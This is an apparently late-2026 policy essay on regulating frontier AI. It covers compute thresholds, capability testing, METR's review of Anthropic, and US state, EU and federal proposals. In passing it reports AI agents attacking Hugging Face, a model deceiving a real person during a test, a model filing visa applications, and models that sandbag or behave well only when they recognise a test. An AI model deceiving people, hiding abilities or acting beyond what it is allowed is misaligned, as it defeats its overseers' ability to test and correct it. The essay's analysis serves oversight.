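No regulator could examine every model, so most proposals start with a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations of training compute, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Governments like this measure because they can estimate it before training begins. For example, a developer with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach California's threshold in about 58 days.

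10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

A company that reserves those chips for more than two months is probably planning a model above California's threshold.

Computation thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, two years after someone trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, someone else can match it with about a ninth as many.

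10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

The second model would be as dangerous as the first, but California's threshold would not cover it. After another year, a matching model would fall below the EU's threshold too. The threefold estimate was rough, and the true figure could have been anywhere from about twofold to fivefold a year. If methods now improve twice as fast as the threefold figure implies, the computation needed to match the first model falls ninefold a year, to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations after two years.

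A government could keep lowering the threshold for training computation, but doing so would cover more and more harmless models. Training computation is also a poor guide to danger because it excludes the extra computing power a user can give a model to think for longer.

Ball told Wiblin that compute thresholds would become outdated and that governments should regulate companies instead of models. Such a law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. It could cover the company's security, internal use of models and handling of incidents, which matter whatever the size of the model. It would also cover research models like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face.

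But a spending threshold, like a compute threshold, would miss a small team that makes a dangerous model by retraining an open-weight one. Both are more useful for deciding which developers to examine first, because new abilities usually appear first in the largest models of the richest companies. A regulator that tests those models gets early warning of what smaller developers may be able to build a year or two later.

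### From a test score to real harm

In a dangerous-capability test, experts check whether a model could help someone cause a particular kind of harm. They start with a route to that harm, such as making a virus, and identify the steps where most people fail. Since they can't carry out a real attack, they write tasks that resemble those steps. To find out the most the model can do, they switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let it try repeatedly. They then compare its results with those of human experts, or of beginners working without AI. The safeguards need a separate test to see whether an outsider could get past them.

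A regulator can miss a dangerous capability by testing a model too few times. In the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. A tester who ran the exercise once would probably have seen the model fail. But if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten will almost certainly succeed at least once.

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

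A model with a low score can therefore still be dangerous. A high score can also overstate the danger, because the exercise may leave out obstacles such as alert defenders.

Outside testers often have little time and depend on the developer for information. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

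### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The gap between a model's test scores and the harm it could do is especially wide in biology. Models beat experts on written questions about laboratory work, but growing a virus also takes manual skill. To measure that gap, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

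The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless. The researchers randomly chose 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody told either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

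Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

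This is good evidence that those models could not turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist, but weak evidence that they gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who is better at spotting a model's mistakes. The trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

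The models have also changed since the trial ended in August 2025. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator could run such trials continuously to learn how fast the danger was growing. But if it waited for a new trial before each decision, either companies would have to hold back every model for months or the regulator would always be judging an old one.

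### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use because it recognises the test. Training alone can cause this. It rewards good behaviour in the situations that developers think to check, so a model can learn to be careful in situations that look like checks. A model might also hide an ability by failing a task on purpose. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

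As an invented example, suppose that one model in ten would sabotage its developer, and that a test flags 90% of those models and no harmless ones. Passing the test would then lower the chance that a model is a saboteur from 10% to about 1%.

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose saboteurs recognise the test four times in five and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 18% of them, and a model that passes still has about an 8% chance of being a saboteur.

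(0.1 × 0.82) ÷ (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9) ≈ 8.4%

The tester knew before starting that the chance was 10%, so they learned very little from the pass. A failure would still be strong evidence of danger.

Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has identified the task as a possible test, but the reasoning may not include them. Testers can also make the test more realistic, but that has risks, as the UK institute found when Mythos 5 began deceiving a real person. So a regulator also needs to know how a model behaves when employees use it for real work.

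### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release was not enough. It has since negotiated better access. In October 2026, for instance, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

METR's closest look at a developer was at Anthropic, where it tried to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models' scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so, unlike IAEA inspectors, it mostly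 had to rely on Anthropic's records.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the figure was 1.4 when other companies' models were included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

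Outsiders could not have learned all this from released models. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public data could be read as a single jump when Mythos appeared, but the scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

Most of the supporting evidence is still secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Partway through the assessment, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

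Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and publishing the details might well have made the race more dangerous. But the public has to trust METR's judgment, and METR admits that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. A government inspector with a legal right to the evidence could study it confidentially without that risk. The auditors that the White House accord requires will need similar access.

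METR's access also let it check what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

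The tiny measured difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because the company had set its threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration by November. In a securities filing early that month, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

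Outside reviewers had caught a plainer mistake in an earlier report. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe, citing a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own tests. A regulator with only the company's report would have had no good reason to believe the conclusion, even though it was correct.

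### Can employees speak to evaluators?

METR got much of its information from employees, who can explain what internal data means and point out what is missing. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation into their handling of sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

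OpenAI said on October 9 that the three had broken clear policies and committed a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

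OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. An AI company has secrets worth protecting, and it can't let every employee decide what to share. But the dismissals may discourage other employees whichever side is right. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. The three researchers said they feared the company's handling of their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

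A law could reduce this uncertainty by stating what employees may tell an approved evaluator and giving them a secure way to do it. It would also require the evaluator to keep the information secret and forbid the company from punishing anyone for following the procedure.

### Who should have to prove what?

Testing can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, because one success is enough, but it can't rule one out, since a better tester or a newer tool might reveal it. Inside access adds evidence about how the model behaves at work and how fast its successors are improving. Many cases will still be inconclusive, so the law needs a rule for handling them.

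American law has put the burden of proof on companies in some cases and on the government in others. In 1960 a drug company asked the Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects, but she refused to approve it because the company had not given her enough evidence that it was safe. Most American families therefore escaped the harm that thalidomide did to thousands of children elsewhere. For industrial chemicals, a 1976 law put the burden on the government to show that a chemical was dangerous. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years building a case against asbestos and banned most products containing it in 1989. A court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not justified it well enough.

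These cases favour putting the burden on the developer, which also has the evidence and can afford the tests. But Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and patients can die waiting. A similar delay for every AI model would deprive people of useful tools.

Collingridge's advice suggests a compromise: the burden of proof could depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A developer that sells access to a closed model can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If tests are inconclusive, a government could let the developer release such a model under close monitoring unless the government can show good reason to stop it. The developer would have to make the case for safety before releasing the weights of a highly capable model or letting it do AI research with little supervision.

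Since nobody can prove that a model is harmless, the law would have to set a standard that a careful company could meet. For instance, it might require that independent experts be unable to get dangerous help from the model within a fixed period, with its safeguards switched off. A developer that withheld relevant evidence from the experts would fail the standard, because otherwise companies would gain by keeping regulators ignorant.

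## Do present and proposed rules meet these conditions?

None of the rules in force meets all six conditions. American state laws make developers describe their risks but don't let anyone stop a model. The European Union can order a model off the market, but it has much less power over a model that never leaves the company. The US executive branch approves releases under a framework it has not made public. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would close many of these gaps, but none has passed, and most provisions of the strongest bill would take effect only after 18 months.

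### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

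California's SB 53 applies to what happens inside the company, which many rules do not. But each company writes its own safety framework. The state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, but not for setting an easy standard, and no state official can block a release.

An early dispute showed how much room companies have to interpret their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

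The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the penalty alone won't deter it, though a lawsuit would also embarrass the company.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that state law counts most kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in did not count as a loss of control under SB 53. Regulators will therefore miss many of the small failures they need to learn from.

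New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers roughly the same companies as California's law, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed a tougher version in June 2025, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite, modeled on California's law, that dropped the ban. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

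Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will influence policy elsewhere. The state may go further. In November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for state safety standards and an emergency power to shut down a model. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such proposals assume officials will recognise an imminent catastrophe, but don't say what evidence would be enough or whether anyone has practised a shutdown.

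### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally capable. The act covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe and does not exempt open-weight models this large. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attack.

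These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is enough to affect its decisions.

The Commission can also demand access to a model and have its own experts test it. If they find a serious risk, the Commission can make the developer reduce it, restrict sales or withdraw the model. Among the laws now in force for frontier models, the EU's comes closest to meeting the conditions, but the Commission could not recall an open-weight model.

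The act's main weakness is that it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission expects developers to manage risks throughout the development of models they will sell, but a research model that nobody plans to sell, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, could fall outside the rules. The act also exempts military AI, so it doesn't cover armies that lose control of a model.

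The EU was also slow. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers then "scrambled" to add general-purpose models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Enforcement against the developers of those models began more than five years after the first proposal. The Commission can at least change the compute threshold without lawmakers passing a new act.

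The public can't easily judge how well the reporting duty works, because the Commission won't say when OpenAI reported its agents' use of the German wiki.

### Approval without a statute

President Trump's order of June 2 only invited developers to give the government early access to their models. Ten days later, the export-control order against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that displeased officials, which made the invitation harder to refuse. The administration then drew up a framework for reviewing new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this framework a de facto licensing system.

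By mid-October the administration had not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would affect detection, because the UK's AI Security Institute has produced some of the best public evidence about what American models can do.

This arrangement lets officials stop a release quickly. But developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike. A system for approving releases also does little about models that a company keeps for its own use.

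### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 covers more of what happens inside the companies but has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will oversee all of this.

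The accord at first had no deadlines, but on December 3 the White House published some that it had agreed on with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

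A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every commitment on time and learn nothing new about its models. If an auditor found something alarming, only the company could decide to stop. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The task force that oversees the accord has used stronger language, warning companies in October that it would not tolerate late reports or failure to fix problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, one of its leaders, is building a system for companies to report such incidents. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, when it began a 120-day effort,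 ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

The accord covers more of a model's life than the EU's act does, because it starts to apply during training. It would be a good basis for a law, and its text allows for the possibility that legislators may eventually make the measures compulsory. It is currently a promise that covers only six companies, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

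### Three bills in Congress

Lawmakers have written three bills that would make this kind of oversight law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since released a revised version, which Obernolte has not joined. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced on December 3 that he was introducing the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published its outline on November 19 and its text on December 2.

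This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who would do the testing. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Evaluators inside AI companies could look at monitoring records as the work happened, whereas METR had to negotiate for access and accept Anthropic's redactions. But they might grow too friendly with the people they inspect, which is why the nuclear regulator limits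 how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private testing organisations. In the July version of FRONTIER, a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This would let the government use specialists it could not afford to employ. But a tester that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster as well as more independent.

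The bills also differ over what happens after the tests. MONITOR would create a full licensing system, putting the burden of proof on developers to win approval before they release an advanced model. SAFE would require models to meet government standards and let the commerce secretary block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to block a model would have less to measure it against, and a company appealing the decision would have less to cite.

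SAFE's test before internal deployment would come earlier than a licence for release. It might still have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's model attacked while the company was testing it. For such cases, the most useful part of the draft may be having evaluators present, if they can watch the tests and order a halt.

FRONTIER improves on the state laws in two ways. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, its July version bases coverage on how much a company spends on AI research, much as Dean Ball recommended, so a company could not avoid coverage by training a powerful model with less computation. It also counts any loss of control or theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt.

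SAFE includes civil penalties and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could have sought compensation without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it. Liability would add little deterrence against a disaster that would ruin the developer anyway.

### Waiting 18 months

The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, while most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as a targeted one for serious and immediate danger.

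A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. But if Congress had passed such a law in early June 2025, most of it would have taken effect only now, after Claude Mythos Preview, the break-in at Hugging Face and the UK institute's incident. If the next Congress passed it in July 2027, the main rules would start in January 2029.

During the wait, officials could stop a model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to tell them when to do so. Congress could reduce this problem by starting the simplest duties first. Companies could begin reporting incidents and keeping monitoring records within weeks, since several say they already do both. The July version of FRONTIER is faster on paper, giving the under secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including the minimum contents of a company's safety framework.

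Congress can write a bill quickly, but passing one is harder. FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and if he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

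### A limit on growth in capabilities

SAFE is the first of these bills to directly address the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs is easier to check, but it controls progress only loosely. If CAISI let a company double its training computation each year, and better methods made each operation three times as productive over the same year, the company's effective computation would still grow sixfold annually.

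growth in effective computation = growth in computation × growth in efficiency = 2 × 3 = 6

If AI researchers began improving methods ninefold a year, the same bound would allow 18-fold growth. CAISI would have to tighten the bound whenever methods started improving faster, and the companies would usually know about the change before CAISI did.

A bound on capabilities avoids this problem but is hard to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had a wide margin of error, and a company limited to twice the old rate could cite similar uncertainty to dispute almost any finding that it had broken the rule. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead defines pacing as controlling when developers reach a specified level of capability. That might be easier to enforce, because a regulator would need to recognise one level instead of measuring a rate.

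The oversight requirement also needs a quantitative standard. If a company's agents make 10,000 changes to its code each day and 50 employees spend eight hours reviewing them, each employee has 200 changes to review and less than two and a half minutes for each. Even if a person approves every change, it would be hard to call that meaningful oversight.

Despite these difficulties, the power fills a gap left by all the other regimes. If models improve faster than people can check them, a rule that requires testing only finished models will fall further behind each year.

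### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company said the draft represented the proposals it had been making since June, which Amodei modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Politico report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.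 An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

These narrow terms address Patel's fear of vague powers, since an official could not block a model over its opinion about tariffs by claiming that it was about to kill 50 people. But the word "imminent" is a problem because a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen might be available for months before anyone tried, and the government might not be able to prove that an attack was near until it was too late to prevent it. The draft's grounds for blocking a model also leave out automated AI research, one of the four risks that Amodei wanted tests for in June.

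Aviation law is stricter in both respects. A manufacturer must show that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers. If the agency later finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same type probably share, it can ground every aircraft of that type without proving that a crash is imminent.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. He thinks it reflects Anthropic's business interests. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), other critics complained that the draft let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. This complaint is less fair than Hashim's, because California's law uses the same figures and any legal definition of a catastrophe needs a threshold. The problem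 is that the draft makes the threshold a condition for acting, while California uses it only to define what companies must report on.

### Banning superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Sanders said in September that it would immediately halt work on more powerful AI and outlaw any system "that humanity cannot fully control". A company could not build such a system even for its own use, so the ban would apply before one could be released, deployed internally or stolen.

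Sanders describes superintelligence by whether people can control it, whereas most people define it by how capable it is. Focusing on control has an advantage, because a very capable system that people could reliably direct and switch off would be less of a threat. But OpenAI did not fully control the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody would call them superintelligent. If "fully" means perfectly, the ban would already apply to models that companies sell today. If it means something less, the new Department of AI would need a test for control, and would have to apply it before the system existed. In practice, the pause on more powerful AI would matter more than the ban, because inspectors could enforce the pause by limiting computation. The pause would also have the greatest drawback, because it would stop safe models along with dangerous ones.

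### Cost, competition and delay

Companies object first to the burden of regulation. Before California passed SB 53, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called it an "overly prescriptive and burdensome framework" that might hold back development without making models safer, according to Kiowa County Press. He also said the bill was not tied to measurable standards. Lekas had a point about standards, since companies set their own under SB 53, but a stricter law would be the remedy.

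The same compliance cost is a heavier burden for a smaller company. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer at California's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend 4% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04%. Rules can therefore protect the largest companies from smaller competitors, even when the largest companies complain about them.

Supporters of FRONTIER reply that it would cover only the few companies that develop the most powerful models and would exempt start-ups. This protects competition, but it also exempts small teams that retrain open-weight models to make them dangerous. Legislators could lighten the burden on small developers without leaving this gap if the government paid for the tests. A small developer would then have to submit a risky model for testing but would not need its own compliance department.

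Different state laws add to the cost. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from American Action Forum, sets out the argument that one federal standard would spare developers a patchwork of state rules. The Act, a draft that was the forerunner of FRONTIER, would have overridden state AI laws. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support such a bill before he persuaded Trahan, according to the research institute LawAI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September combined a similar override with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. That month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked senators for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, and urged them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

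A model released in Illinois is equally available in Texas, so a uniform rule makes sense if it is strong enough. But as long as federal law is weak, only state laws require American developers to disclose these risks. SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER would all let states keep stronger rules.

Delay is a more serious objection to MONITOR than to the others, because it would make developers wait for approval. OpenAI has proposed compulsory tests by CAISI with a deadline, after which a developer could release its model even if CAISI had not finished. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the tests would then be effective only if CAISI had enough staff. An overworked agency would let models through before it had finished testing them.

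Congress could avoid most of this delay by paying for enough staff. If five developers each released a frontier model every two months, and testing each model took one team six weeks, the agency would need about four teams.

5 developers × 6 models a year × 6 weeks ÷ 52 weeks ≈ 3.5 teams

Hiring even a dozen such teams would cost very little compared with what the developers spend. Finding enough qualified people would be harder, because the developers want to hire them too.

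Even a quick review delays some benefits. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found roughly 5,000 serious software flaws a month. If a regulator had kept the model from everyone for a month, many of those flaws would have stayed open for a month longer. But Anthropic was withholding the model from the public at the time, and a licensing law could similarly let trusted defenders use a model during its review. That would preserve much of the benefit, though it would help less with uses that depend on wide access, such as medical advice for people who can't see a doctor.

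### How the rules compare

The Sanders and Casar bill is missing from the table because a ban depends mainly on whether officials can recognise the systems it forbids.

| Rule and status | Coverage | Detection | Power to stop | Compliance | Security of weights | Speed | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53:** in force | Large developers | Companies' own reports | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Companies must explain their measures | 15 days to report most incidents | Companies send risk summaries to the state |
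| **RAISE Act:** starts January 2027 | Large developers | Companies' own reports | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Companies must explain their measures | 72 hours to report incidents | Companies must address it in their frameworks |
| **EU AI Act:** in force | Models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | Companies' tests; the Commission can run its own | Yes | Fines of up to 3% of revenue | Required | 2 to 15 days to report incidents | Weak for models nobody sells |
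| **June order and unpublished framework:** in use | Unpublished | Government review before release | Yes, in practice | Threat of export controls | Unpublished | Fast | Little effect |
| **September accord:** voluntary | Six companies | Internal teams and hired auditors | None | No penalties | No specific commitment | First deadlines on December 31 | Yes, from training onwards |
| **FRONTIER Act:** introduced in July, since revised | Companies that spend most on AI research | Licensed private testers | Yes, in the revised version | Private testers check | Companies must report theft | Main rules due within 180 days in the July version | Companies must report loss of control |
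| **MONITOR Act:** announced December 3 | Advanced models | Private testers | Yes; release needs approval | No approval, no release | Depends on licence terms | Depends on staffing | Weak if approval applies only at release |
| **SAFE AI Act:** discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Civil penalties and liability | Depends on the standards | Emergency orders at once; most rules after 18 months | Tests before internal deployment |
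| **Anthropic's bill:** leaked draft | Frontier developers | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Only for imminent mass harm | Periodic outside evaluations | Required in Amodei's June proposal | 72 hours to report imminent risks | The government could block use as well as release |

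## Can rules hold when rival countries and open models are beyond their reach?

American and European laws bind companies that operate or sell there. If a developer elsewhere can soon build an equally capable model, or if anyone can download one, strict rules for the leading companies may only delay the danger. Patel expected the delay to be short. In March 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that within 12 months "everyone and their mother" would be able to train models as good as the best ones of that time.

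Few groups could afford the computing power to train an advanced AI model, but once one developer publishes the weights of such a model, others don't need to train their own.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of which have open weights, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The three-month figure is probably lower partly because it includes open-weight models from American companies such as Meta.

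Both estimates use benchmark scores, but a model can match another's scores and still do worse on long, messy tasks. The practical lag is therefore probably longer than the measured one, which makes Patel's 12 months a reasonable guess.

A lead of a few months is valuable if defenders use it. Early users of Mythos Preview found about 5,000 serious software flaws a month. At that rate, a seven-month lead would let defenders find about 35,000 before attackers could download a comparable model, although someone would still have to repair them. Defences against a pathogen take longer to build because they depend on laboratories, hospitals and DNA suppliers in many countries.

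Faster progress would not give defenders more time. If AI now improves twice as fast as before, a seven-month lag is a larger gap in ability than it used to be, but models that far behind still reach today's level within seven months.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

An open-weight model is a set of files that people can copy to their own computers, where it runs without connecting to the developer. If the developer later deletes the files from its website, those copies remain, and criminals will ignore any change to the licence. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model's safeguards can fix it for every user at once, but users of an open-weight model can keep the old version.

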